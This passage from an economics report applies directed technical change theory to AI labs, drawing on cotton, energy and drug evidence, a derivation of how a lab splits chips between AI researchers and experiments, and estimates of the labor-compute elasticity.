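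Romero (2021) studied the Spanish cotton industry. Patents on cotton technology increased at every stage of production when Spain forced its colonies into closer trade, and shifted toward weaving when it lost them. Cotton goods also temporarily became more expensive relative to goods made from other fibers. Romero sees this as consistent with strongly directed technical change. But a larger market for cotton goods can raise their price without any new technology, so the price evidence is weaker than in Britain, where the supply of an input changed.

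### Energy: a low elasticity

Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021), in *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity*, estimated a very low short-run elasticity of substitution between energy and a combination of capital and labor in the American economy. The working-paper version calls it "near Leontief", meaning close to zero, where firms need inputs in fixed proportions. For example, a truck with a given engine burns about the same amount of fuel per mile however many drivers its owner hires. Känzig and Williamson, in *Unraveling the drivers of energy-saving technical change*, used the same kind of production function with quarterly data and estimated an elasticity of 0.026.

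At such a low elasticity, inventors should respond to scarce energy by making each unit of it do more work. No statistical office records the energy efficiency of a whole economy's technology, so economists have to infer it. If firms minimize their costs, the CES function implies

$$\text{growth of } A_E = \text{growth of } \frac{Y}{E} \;-\; \frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma} \times \text{growth of } s_E$$

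Here Y is output, E is energy use, $A_E$ is energy efficiency and $s_E$ is the cost of energy as a share of the value of output. Growth means the change in the logarithm. Output per unit of energy can rise both because technology improves and because firms replace some expensive energy with other inputs. The last term removes the effect of that replacement. When σ is close to zero, firms replace almost no energy, so nearly all of the rise in output per unit of energy counts as better technology.

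Measured energy efficiency can depend heavily on σ. Suppose that during an oil shock output per unit of energy rises by 10% and energy's share of costs rises by half. The implied change in energy efficiency is a gain of about 9% if σ is 0.026, roughly zero if σ is 0.2, and a fall of 27% if σ is 0.5. This weakens the energy case as a test of the theory, because the same estimate of σ is used both to predict the direction of technology and to measure it. The choice of σ matters less over several decades, because output per unit of energy can keep rising while energy's share of costs cannot exceed 100%.

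Using the low estimate, Hassler and colleagues found that energy-saving progress began to rise quickly with the oil shocks of the 1970s. Känzig and Williamson found a sharp acceleration at about the same time. American output and energy use grew together for the first twenty years after the Second World War. After that, output kept growing exponentially while energy use grew much more slowly. According to their analysis, neither the changing mix of industries nor renewable energy explains the difference.

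Progress in saving other inputs also moved as the theory suggests. In *Energy-Saving Technical Change* (2012), an earlier version of their paper, Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson found that energy-saving progress tended to be fast over the medium run when progress in saving capital and labor was slow. Känzig and Williamson found that when a supply shock raised energy prices, energy-saving innovation increased after some delay and other kinds of innovation decreased. This looks like the trade-off in Kennedy's model.

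But Känzig and Williamson attribute only about a third of the variation in energy-saving technology to energy price shocks, even after eight years. They attribute most of the rest to improvements unrelated to energy prices, and suggest government programs such as Energy Star as one source. Their method assigns as much of the remaining variation as possible to this category, so it could include many different causes. Energy scarcity seems to have made energy-saving research more attractive because the elasticity was low, but scarcity was not the main cause of energy-saving progress over the whole period.

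A quarterly elasticity also misses slower kinds of substitution. When a factory's old furnace wears out, the owner may choose a more efficient model that has been on sale for years. Output per unit of energy then rises without any new invention, but with σ fixed at 0.026 the formula counts the increase as new technology. Some early models explained the higher long-run elasticity by this gradual replacement of equipment.

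Studies of actual products and patents avoid this problem. *Market Size in Innovation* (Acemoglu and Linn, 2004) describes work by Richard Newell, Adam Jaffe and Robert Stavins on air conditioners sold by Sears. Between 1960 and 1980, the typical model became much cheaper but not much more energy-efficient. Between 1980 and 1990, its cost hardly changed but it became much more efficient, which Newell and his colleagues attribute to higher energy prices. David Popp also found that patents on energy-saving technology rose strongly with energy prices. These results make it much less likely that the change in direction comes only from the formula.

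Recent work suggests that the response also depends on how many users can adopt an invention. In a 2026 conference paper, Soliman finds that after energy price shocks, industries with long-lived equipment shift less toward clean innovation than other industries and reduce their energy use per unit of output less. A more efficient furnace has few buyers while most factories' furnaces still work. Scarcity therefore leads to less research when the scarce input is tied to equipment that firms cannot quickly replace.

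Estimates of how much directed research can make up for a low elasticity depend on a model's assumptions as well as on data. In their 2019 working paper, Hassler and colleagues projected that fossil energy's share of income would eventually rise to a little below 10%. Without research directed at saving energy, the share would approach 100%, because a scarce input that nothing can replace eventually takes almost all income. The projection goes far outside the historical range, but it shows how two inputs can be near-perfect complements within a year and fairly good substitutes over decades. The same might be true of experiment compute if a lab had enough time to develop better methods.

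### Medicine: market size by itself

A drug company's research on heart disease becomes more profitable when there are more heart patients. Little or no price effect offsets this, since each patient needs treatment regardless of how many others there are. To measure how research responds to market size, Acemoglu and Linn looked at market changes caused by the aging of the American population. They did not simply compare sales with the number of new drugs, because a good new drug itself increases sales.

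They divided prescription drugs into 33 categories and used surveys from the late 1990s to estimate how much each age group spent on each category. They held these spending patterns fixed and let only the total income of each age group change between 1970 and 2000. As the baby boomers reached middle age, the potential market grew for drugs that middle-aged people use and shrank for drugs that young people use, regardless of which drugs companies had invented.

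A 1% larger potential market led to about 4% more new nongeneric drugs, with a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points. The response was similar for drugs with an active ingredient that was new to the American market. Actual drug use also rose by about 4% for each 1% rise in the potential market. If this holds for the whole period, the number of new drugs rose roughly in proportion to the actual market, as the theory predicts.

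Acemoglu and Linn also checked whether the response made commercial sense. They estimated that a 2.5% larger potential market would lead to about one more nongeneric drug in a category over five years. At 1999 levels of spending, that growth would add about $1.5 billion in revenue over the fifteen-year life of a typical drug. Developing a drug cost about $800 million, so one more drug is a plausible response.

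The fourfold response describes the direction of research rather than its total amount, because it compares drug categories with each other and removes changes over time that were common to all of them. Without that adjustment, a 1% larger market is associated with only about 0.2% more nongeneric drugs. This lower figure is hard to interpret because other things also changed drug approvals over these decades, but companies may mostly have moved research from one kind of drug to another.

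The main result holds after controlling for federal research funding, years of life lost to each disease and earlier trends in approvals. It is less robust to how the categories are weighted. When every category counts equally, the estimate for nongeneric drugs falls from 3.8 to 1.8 and is no longer statistically significant. Leaving out antibiotics has about the same effect. The estimates for new active ingredients stay above 4 in both cases, but they are also not significant when antibiotics are left out.

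The patent results are harder to explain. Acemoglu and Linn found no significant relationship between patents and the size of the American market, but they did find one between patents and the size of the combined market of the United States, Western Europe and Japan five or ten years later. This may be because companies think about profit more when they choose which drugs to develop than when they look for new compounds. Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins (2021), in *Market Size and Research*, note that earlier work had left open whether the scientific research behind new drugs responds to market size.

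For AI research, the drug results are evidence for only the market-size effect. An improvement to AI labor is more widely useful when there are more AI researchers, much as a new drug is more widely useful when there are more patients. But AI researchers in the same lab also compete for the same experiment compute, which creates a price effect that the drug market mostly lacks.

### Larger changes than any of these

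None of these cases involves an input that became a hundred times as abundant within a few years. Drug markets changed gradually with demographics, and the sudden change in cotton was much smaller than the 100-fold rise in six months that OpenAI reported in the share of its research compute going to internal AI coders. Economists estimated the elasticity between types of cotton from ordinary variations in prices and harvests, and an elasticity measured this way may not hold over a hundredfold increase.

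Another difference is that AI labor can do research, while the abundant inputs in these industries, such as Indian cotton, could not. AI labor can work on improving either experiments or AI researchers, so a large increase in it could speed up research on both inputs, even where the theory correctly predicts which one gets more research. There is little historical evidence on how large this effect would be.

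## How one lab would choose when its researchers run on its own chips

The inventors of cotton gins, air conditioners and heart drugs sold what they invented. An AI lab mostly uses its research methods itself, so it has no market price or sales forecast to use in deciding which input to improve. The price effect and the market-size effect still apply, because the lab can consider how much more research it would get done if it improved each input.

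### Price and market inside a firm

Making AI labor 1% more efficient has the same effect on research as running 1% more AI researchers, so the gain is the marginal product of AI labor multiplied by 1% of its quantity. The marginal product again serves as the price, and the quantity serves as the market size because it is the number of AI researchers the improvement reaches. For experiment compute, the price is what one more experiment would add to research, and the market size is the number of experiments the lab runs.

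Suppose a lab has 10,000 AI researchers and runs 300 experiments a week. One more AI researcher would add one unit of progress a week, and one more weekly experiment would add 50. Making the AI researchers 1% more efficient is like adding 100 of them, which is worth 100 units. Making experiments 1% more efficient is like adding three a week, which is worth 150 units. The lab should therefore improve its experiments, because the high value of each one outweighs the large number of AI researchers. If one more weekly experiment added only 20 units, making experiments 1% more efficient would add only 60, and the lab should improve its AI researchers instead.

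A lab keeps the whole benefit of an invention and needs no patent, but this doesn't change the direction of research. In a footnote to the 2002 version of the model, Acemoglu notes that the same equations for bias would hold if a planner chose technology for the whole economy. A lab's managers are in a similar position, at least if they want as much research as possible from their inputs.

### Kennedy's formula

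In the example, the experiments are worth 300 × 50 = 15,000 units in total when each is valued at its marginal product, and the AI researchers are worth 10,000. Experiment compute therefore has an input share of 60%, and AI labor has 40%. A 1% improvement to experiments raises research effort by 0.6%, and a 1% improvement to AI researchers raises it by 0.4%.

Kennedy's model rests on this relationship. Acemoglu writes it for a whole economy. For a lab with fixed quantities of both inputs, it becomes

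$$\text{growth of } F = s_C \times \text{growth of } A_C \;+\; s_L \times \text{growth of } A_L$$

where $s_C$ and $s_L$ are the shares of experiment compute and AI labor, which add up to one. A given percentage gain is thus worth most on the input with the larger share. The lab doesn't have to estimate the price effect and the market-size effect separately, because a share is already a price multiplied by a quantity. The elasticity of substitution σ matters because it determines how the shares change when one input becomes more abundant.

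Even when the two inputs have very unequal shares, the lab keeps improving both, because Kennedy's frontier, the trade-off between progress on one and progress on the other, bends outward. A lab that already puts most of its effort into one input would give up a lot of progress on the other to gain a little more on the first. Suppose the lab could improve either input by 10% a year if it did nothing else, and the frontier between these two points is a quarter circle. The best mix then has growth rates in the same ratio as the shares. With equal shares, the lab improves both inputs by 7.1% a year. If the share of experiments is 91%, it improves experiments by nearly 10% a year and AI researchers by 1%.

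The weak point of Kennedy's model is its assumption that firms maximize the current rate of growth. Acemoglu finds this hard to justify, as the economist Paul Samuelson did in 1965. A firm should care about all its future profits. For example, a lab that expects experiments to become its main constraint in two years might start work on compute-saving methods now, even if AI labor has the larger share today. The objection doesn't invalidate the formula, which only adds up the effects of two improvements. But the formula gives the value of an improvement at the current shares, so a lab that looks ahead also needs to forecast the shares.

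### OpenAI's input shares in 2024

If a company spends each dollar where it brings the most progress, the last dollar spent on each input adds the same amount of progress, and each input's share of cost equals its share of value. The company can then tell from its accounts which improvement it should prefer.

The news outlet The Information reported that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. Whitfill and Wu treat this as the best data available. Taken at face value, these figures put compute at 59% of the combined spending and labor at 41%. With those shares, a 1% improvement in experiment efficiency would have been worth about 1.4 times as much as a 1% improvement in researchers' productivity.

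The research organization Epoch AI traced the compute figure to documents that investors received in September 2024 and journalists later saw. The figures for the last quarter of that year were therefore projections. The documents also spread the cost of research compute over "multiple years", so OpenAI probably used more than the $1 billion listed for 2024. Epoch AI assumes two years, which gives $2 billion. The documents listed another $3 billion for training, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates training from research. Epoch AI therefore combines the two into $5 billion for research and development compute, about a tenth of it for final training runs.

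Labor is just as uncertain, because salaries don't include stock and some of them go to people who do no research. According to Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, a newsletter article on OpenAI's financial statements, the company's research and development expenses in 2024 were $7.81 billion. That is about $2.8 billion more than Epoch AI's estimate for compute, and some of the difference may be researchers' stock. The table shows how much the share of compute depends on these choices.

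| Cost of research compute | Cost of labor | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion, as reported | $0.7 billion in salaries | 59% |
| $2 billion, if the reported cost covers half of what OpenAI used | $0.7 billion in salaries | 74% |
| $4.5 billion, everything except final training runs | $0.7 billion in salaries | 87% |
| $2 billion | $2.8 billion, all other research and development expenses | 42% |

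Compute has the larger share in three of the four rows, but the last row is not unreasonable. Cost shares can also differ from value shares. Good researchers are hard to hire quickly, so a lab may spend less on them than it would like, and the last dollar it spends on researchers may then bring more progress than the last dollar it spends on chips. If that dollar brought twice as much progress, labor's share of value in the first row would be 58% instead of 41%.

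Figures for other companies look similar. Epoch AI compared their 2025 spending on research and development compute with their spending on staff. Compute made up 75% of the combined total at MiniMax in the first nine months of the year and 72% at Z.ai in the first half. At Anthropic it was at least 59%, although this estimate comes from press reports and is less reliable. The compute spending includes final training runs, and the staff spending includes pay for people outside research.

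In all these cases, labor means people. We can infer little from the figures about a lab where most researchers are AI systems, because the lab uses its chips to run them instead of paying them salaries.

### Dividing the chips

The equations so far take the amounts of AI labor and experiment compute as given. But a lab with too many untested ideas can switch off some of its AI researchers and use their chips for experiments. The following derivation illustrates that choice and is original to this report, not a published result.

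Suppose the lab has K chips for research. It uses C of them for experiments and $K_L$ to run AI researchers, so that $C + K_L = K$, and it can move any chip from one use to the other at no cost. Labor efficiency $A_L$ now means research work per chip. The research-effort function is the same as before, with $K_L$ in place of L:

$$F = \left[\gamma\,(A_C C)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)\,(A_L K_L)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

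If a chip adds more in experiments than in running AI researchers, the lab should move it to experiments. It should stop when the last chip adds the same amount in both uses, which means

$$\gamma\, A_C^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\, C^{-\frac{1}{\sigma}} = (1-\gamma)\, A_L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\, K_L^{-\frac{1}{\sigma}}$$

Both sides also contain a factor of $F^{1/\sigma}$, which cancels. Solving for the ratio of chips gives

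$$\frac{C}{K_L} = \left(\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)^{\sigma}\left(\frac{A_C}{A_L}\right)^{\sigma-1}$$

The ratio of input shares is the ratio of marginal products multiplied by the ratio of quantities. The marginal products of a chip are now equal, so

$$\frac{s_C}{s_L} = \frac{MP_C \times C}{MP_{K_L} \times K_L} = \frac{C}{K_L}$$

An input's share of the value of research is therefore its share of the lab's research chips. If a lab has 1,000 chips and uses 909 for experiments and 91 to run its researchers, a 1% gain in experiment efficiency lets it run the same experiments on about nine fewer chips. A 1% gain in labor efficiency frees about one chip. A freed chip is equally useful wherever it came from, so the gain in experiment efficiency is worth about ten times as much.

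A lab that has divided its chips well can choose between two small improvements by looking at how its chips are divided, without knowing σ. It needs σ to judge large improvements, because the shares change as efficiency rises. For example, if half the chips run experiments, making experiments ten times as efficient multiplies research effort by 2.3 at σ = 0.5 and by 5.5 at σ = 2.

### When AI researchers become a hundred times as efficient

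Suppose experiments and AI labor have equal weight (γ = 0.5) and both efficiencies start at 1. The lab then divides its chips evenly, whatever the elasticity. Now suppose AI researchers become a hundred times as efficient, so that $A_L$ is 100 while $A_C$ is still 1. The table shows how the lab then divides its chips, and how much more research it would get from doubling either efficiency next, if it divides its chips again after the doubling.

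| σ | Chips used for experiments | Gain from doubling $A_C$ | Gain from doubling $A_L$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91% | 86% | 6% |
| 0.9 | 61% | 52% | 30% |
| 1 | 50% | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | 1% | 1% | 99% |

At σ = 0.5, the lab moves most of the chips that ran AI researchers to experiments. The remaining AI researchers still do 18 times as much work as before, because each chip does a hundred times as much. Further research work would be of little use without more experiments. Experiments now occupy 91% of the chips, so the lab gains far more from reducing the chips each experiment needs than from making AI researchers more efficient. At σ = 2, AI researchers can replace most experiments and need very few chips for the same work, so the lab gives them almost all its chips. A better experimental method would then improve the use of only 1% of the chips.

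The price effect still applies here, although a chip has the same value in both uses. If test results are scarce and thinking cannot replace them, each one is valuable, so the lab moves chips to experiments. The number of chips in each use therefore reflects both effects.

Even if the lab moves chips to experiments, better AI researchers alone can raise research effort only to a limit. At σ = 0.5, the hundredfold gain in labor efficiency raises research effort 3.3-fold. If AI researchers became infinitely efficient, they would need no chips and the lab could use every chip for experiments, but research effort would still be only four times its original level. The lab can pass this limit by buying more chips or making experiments more efficient.

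At σ = 0.5, research on the more valuable input gradually corrects the imbalance. Doubling experiment efficiency cuts the share of chips used for experiments from 91% to 88%, which makes the next compute-saving improvement slightly less valuable than the last. The split would be even again once experiments, like the AI researchers, had become a hundred times as efficient. At σ = 2, research increases the imbalance. Doubling labor efficiency raises AI labor's share of the chips from 99% to 99.5%, so amplifying AI labor becomes even more attractive. Drandakis and Phelps found the same contrast for whole economies.

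The total number of chips, K, doesn't appear in the equation for the split, so a lab with few chips would divide them in the same proportions as a lab with many, and would prefer the same improvement. This weakens the simple argument that labs short of compute will work on compute-saving methods. A better experimental method saves chips, but so does a model that does the same research work on half the hardware. A general shortage of chips makes both more valuable, by the same percentage. It would lead the lab to prefer experiment efficiency only if experiments already take most of the chips, or if something stops the lab from moving chips to them.

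### What labs publish about their compute

Applying this rule to a real lab requires knowing what share of its research compute runs AI researchers and what share runs experiments. Companies instead publish how they divide compute between research and customers. The table gives the most recent figures for that division.

| Company and period | Research and development | Serving customers | Research share of the two |
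|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025, payments to Microsoft only | $10.59 billion | $6.05 billion | 64% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The first row and the last three are Epoch AI's estimates. The figures for payments to Microsoft come from Cape Fear Advisors' *OpenAI, adding it up*, which draws on OpenAI's audited accounts. These payments are only a rough guide to compute. Some of the money may have paid for other things, and OpenAI's total research and development expenses in 2025 were $19.18 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026).

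These companies spent more on research compute than on serving customers, so research was a major use of chips and did not have to rely on spare ones. Denain and Wu point out that final training runs make up a low share of research spending, not necessarily of research computation. Chips often sit idle between experiments or after a failed job, while engineers keep them busy during a final training run. Experiments therefore account for a smaller share of the computing than of the spending.

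The 2026 figures are larger but less detailed. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for the year, roughly three times its 2025 budget. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The research firm Sacra notes that this total covers more than serving customers, so we cannot tell from it how much went to research.

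None of these figures separates internal AI use from experiments. The closest figure is the 100-fold rise in the share of OpenAI's research compute that runs internal AI coders. This share approximates $K_L/K$, which the rule requires, but its level is unknown. If the share rose from 0.1% to 10%, experiments and training still used most of the chips, and a 1% gain in experiment efficiency could be worth up to nine times as much as a 1% gain in labor efficiency. If it rose from 0.6% to 60%, a 1% gain in labor efficiency would be worth at least 1.5 times as much as a 1% gain in experiment efficiency.

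The rise is weak evidence about σ, because OpenAI's AI coders were also taking over work from human programmers, whom the model leaves out. In the model, better AI researchers get a larger share of the chips only if σ is above one, and the AI coders' share of compute did grow as they improved. But a lab that replaces people with AI systems will use more chips for AI labor even if neither can replace an experiment. A rise would be more informative at a lab where AI systems already did nearly all the work, because it would have to come from the experiments' share.

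### Chips that cannot move

Labs cannot move every chip freely between running AI researchers and running experiments. For example, OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* describes a chip the company designed for running models. Such a chip can run AI researchers efficiently but may be little use for an experiment that trains a model from scratch.

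Suppose that the lab in the example has divided its chips evenly and cannot change the split when its AI researchers become a hundred times as efficient. The table shows how much a 1% gain in experiment efficiency is then worth relative to a 1% gain in labor efficiency.

| σ | Chips move freely | Chips stay evenly divided |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 times as much | 100 times as much |
| 1 | the same | the same |
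| 2 | 1/100 as much | 1/10 as much |

Fixed chips make compute-saving research relatively more attractive at both σ = 0.5 and σ = 2. At σ = 0.5, moving chips would relieve part of the shortage of experiments, but the lab can't move them, so it has to rely on better methods. At σ = 2, the lab would like to run AI researchers on nearly all its chips, but half the chips can only run experiments, so improving those experiments still has some value. Fixing the chips doesn't change which improvement is better in either case. Research effort is about 40% lower than it would be if the lab could move its chips.

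The share of chips in each use also no longer indicates how valuable that use is. At σ = 0.5, the lab with fixed chips uses half of them for experiments, but experiments account for 99% of the value of its research. Applying the simple rule to its compute budget would make the two improvements look equally good.

In practice, the restriction may apply in only one direction, because general-purpose chips can run both experiments and AI researchers, while chips designed for running models may suit only AI researchers. This makes no difference to a lab that wants most of its chips for AI researchers anyway. But suppose σ is 0.5 and 30% of the lab's chips can only run models. The lab would like to use 91% of its chips for experiments but can use only 70%. A 1% gain in experiment efficiency is then worth 43 times as much as a 1% gain in labor efficiency, instead of ten times as much. Compute-saving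 methods therefore become more important to a lab with a low elasticity if it buys many chips that can only run models.

The restriction may be weaker than it looks, because many experiments consist largely of running models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. Denain and Wu describe this training as inference-heavy. A chip designed for inference could produce the attempts while other chips update the model. How freely a lab can move its chips therefore depends partly on what it is testing.

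A lab can also pay for more chips. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic has signed about $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. The company still used $5 billion of compute under short-term contracts in the third quarter of 2026, about half its compute and infrastructure expense, and said this cost significantly more than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. If the extra chips can run either models or experiments, their high price makes both kinds of efficiency more valuable without favoring either. If a lab has plenty of chips for running models but has to rent expensive ones for experiments, each experiment it avoids saves the higher price, which strengthens the case for compute-saving research.

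## Estimates of the elasticity between AI labor and compute

How labs respond to price changes can show how well one input replaces another. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. Labs should have increased the share of their research budgets spent on compute if σ is above one, and reduced it if σ is below one.

Whitfill and Wu used this reasoning to make the first empirical estimates of σ for leading AI companies. They got 2.58 with one definition of the compute input and about zero with another. The other estimates in the debate come from manufacturing, interviews and forecasters' judgment.

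### What labs bought as compute got cheaper

The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI systems did no significant research before 2025, so labor here means people. If a lab gets its research done at the lowest cost, the CES function implies

$$\ln\frac{C}{H} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant}$$

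where C is research compute, H is the number of employees, w is their pay and r is the price of compute. If compute per employee rises by 2% whenever pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, σ is 2. Each company has its own constant, so permanent differences between labs don't affect the estimate.

The best pay data come from financial statements, which cover DeepMind until 2023 and OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. Whitfill and Wu filled in the rest from job postings, salary websites and news reports. They used the rental rates of each lab's cloud provider as the price of compute, and sometimes had to guess which chips the lab was using. The headcounts include staff who do no research.

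The research compute data is the weakest part of the estimate. Labs don't publish it, so Whitfill and Wu added up the training compute of each lab's known models and divided by three. They chose this ratio because The Information had reported that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training in 2024. They applied it to every lab in every year. When a lab released no major model in a given year, they reused the previous year's training compute.

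The ratio is probably far off, given how little of OpenAI's research and development compute went to final training runs that year. If the true ratio was constant over the decade, this error changes only the constant in the equation and doesn't affect Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of the elasticity. If the ratio changed, both estimates could be wrong.

The equation also assumes that a lab can hire as many people as it wants at the going rate. If good researchers were hard to find in the early 2020s, labs may have bought chips because they couldn't hire, and this would appear in the regression as substitution. Whitfill agreed in an online discussion that changes in the cost of rapid hiring would bias the estimate.

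### Opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at 2.58 when raw compute is the input, with a standard error of 0.34. The standard error rose to 0.66 when they simulated their own uncertainty about the data. On this estimate, labor and compute are strong substitutes.

But a unit of compute may buy less useful evidence as models grow. A test that was close to the size of the best models in 2016 would be tiny next to those of 2024. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run. They measure this by research compute divided by the compute used for training. The estimating equation becomes

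$$\ln\frac{C}{H} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + (1-\sigma)\ln T + \text{constant}$$

where T is training compute. The estimate of σ is now −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make labor and near-frontier experiments perfect complements.

The same purchases can imply a σ above or below 1, depending on whether the input is measured as compute or as near-frontier experiments. In a hypothetical example, compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to pay, and a lab uses 100 times as much of it per employee. Compute per employee has risen much more than its relative price has fallen, which gives a σ of 2. Suppose the largest models also need 1,000 times as much compute as before. A near-frontier experiment then costs 100 times as much relative to pay, and the lab runs a tenth as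 many per employee. The number of experiments per employee has fallen much less than their relative price has risen, which gives a σ of 0.5.

The table shows how the two estimates change with the sample and the method, with standard errors in parentheses.

| Version | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
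| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Using only pay differences that come from local wages | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The last row deals with the possibility that another factor, such as researchers becoming more productive, raised both pay and compute use. All these standard errors are probably too small, because Whitfill and Wu group the data by company and have only four companies.

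Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions, but they give an argument against the first. If raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't change the estimate, but doing so changes it completely. Their figure for research compute is training compute divided by three, which weakens this argument because the regression controls for part of what it is meant to explain.

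The same shortcut undermines the second estimate. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments is the same for every lab in every year. The regression can then measure only whether labs with the same training compute had fewer employees when pay was relatively high. There was almost no such relationship. Because the number of experiments never varies in the data, the result is little evidence of how a lab would trade experiments against researchers. Whitfill and Wu warn that the assumption could make this estimate "badly wrong".

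There is also some direct evidence against a σ of zero. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years. If such experiments were indispensable, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it did not.

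Small experiments don't seem to be enough either. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) found that the largest algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that pretraining algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. A lab that tested everything on small models would miss some of the best ideas. The right measure of the input is probably somewhere between raw compute and near-frontier experiments, so the elasticity probably lies between the estimates based on those two measures.

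### Allowing for better algorithms

The raw-compute version treats a unit of computation as equally useful in 2014 and 2024. Readers of an earlier version, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that better algorithms had raised experiment efficiency, $A_C$, by letting a lab run more experiments on the same chips, so useful compute had become cheaper than the rental price suggests.

When Whitfill and Wu assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months and lowered the price of compute accordingly, their estimate of σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. The August 2025 version of their paper reports this result in an appendix table and describes it as qualitatively similar to the main one. But the difference matters for the direction of research, because labor and compute are substitutes when σ is above one and complements when it is below. A 95% interval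 would run from about 0.7 to 1.1, so the data don't rule out substitutes. The near-frontier estimate hardly changes, because better algorithms make experiments and final training runs cheaper by the same proportion.

The revision seems to make only half of the necessary correction. Better algorithms lower the price of effective compute, but they also increase the amount of effective compute that a lab gets from its chips. With both changes, the equation is

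$$\ln\frac{A_C\,C}{H} = \sigma \ln\frac{w\,A_C}{r} + \text{constant}$$

Whitfill and Wu adjusted the price on the right side of their equation for algorithmic efficiency, but not the quantity on the left. In a rough calculation that assumes steady growth, their two estimates imply that compute per employee rose about 4.1-fold a year while compute became 1.7 times cheaper relative to pay. Algorithmic efficiency is assumed to have risen 2.8-fold a year. Adjusting both sides for it, effective compute per employee rose 11.7-fold a year and effective compute became 4.9 times cheaper relative to pay, which gives a σ of about 1.5.

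This figure of 1.5 is not a proper estimate, which would require rerunning the regression. But in the steady-growth calculation, the fully corrected σ does not fall below one at any positive rate of algorithmic progress, although faster progress brings it closer to one. The 0.89 is therefore poor evidence that labor and compute are complements.

Even after a complete correction, a high elasticity can be hard to distinguish from a change in what labs need when prices, efficiency and model size all follow trends over the same decade. Labs may have bought more compute per employee because they discovered that larger models work better, and would have done so even if chips had not become cheaper. The same problem affected the energy studies.

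### The argument from manufacturing

Before Whitfill and Wu's paper, Epoch AI had used Oberfield and Raval's 2014 estimate that σ between labor and capital in American manufacturing is about 0.7. Epoch AI pointed out that inputs are often complements to this degree and argued that the same may be true in AI research. If so, a shortage of compute would, fairly early on, stop AI systems from speeding up their own improvement.

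Davidson thinks σ is higher in AI research than in the wider economy, where he says estimates run from about 0.45 to 0.87. For AI research, he thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, which he writes as a range of −0.2 to 0 for ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

His main reason is that a low σ would put an implausibly low ceiling on the speed of progress. If labor and compute have equal weight, a σ below about 0.77 would limit the speedup to less than tenfold, and he doubts that the limit is that low for unlimited numbers of extremely capable AI researchers. They could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early and optimize every part of the software. A factory has few such options, since it can't learn much about making washing machines by making tiny ones. This difference is a good reason not to apply the manufacturing estimate to AI research. But the argument rests on his intuition about the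 ceiling, and guessing the ceiling amounts to guessing σ.

Davidson notes that economists find higher elasticities over longer periods. Charles Jones has suggested that this is because people eventually invent production methods suited to the inputs they have. Davidson suggests that fast AI researchers could reorganize research within days or weeks, in which case σ might look close to one almost from the start. He concludes only that values very close to one should be taken as seriously as the lower estimates.

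A lab deciding what to improve next needs the elasticity for the methods it has now. The long-run elasticity also reflects new methods that suit abundant labor and scarce compute, and inventing such methods is largely what compute-saving research does. In Acemoglu's basic model, an elasticity of σ before technology responds becomes 1/(2 − σ) afterward, if σ is below 2, so 0.5 becomes 0.67 and 0.7 becomes 0.77. Someone who measured only the higher, long-run elasticity would underestimate how strongly the compute shortage had pushed research toward saving compute.

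The same goes for another of Davidson's points, that experiments need less compute as algorithms improve. He acknowledges that one could leave ρ unchanged and count the number of experiments rather than the amount of compute. This is better here because it keeps gains in experiment efficiency separate from changes in σ.

His last argument is that AI can improve in several ways, and a lab can choose the ones that need the least compute. It might extrapolate from small tests or build better software around an existing model. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, likewise expects labs with abundant AI labor to shift toward research that needs less compute. Such a shift would raise σ for a while. But Cunningham and colleagues show that improving one part of an algorithm helps less and less if other necessary parts don't improve. A lab that worked only on the parts it could improve by thinking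 would eventually be held back by the rest.

### Far outside the data

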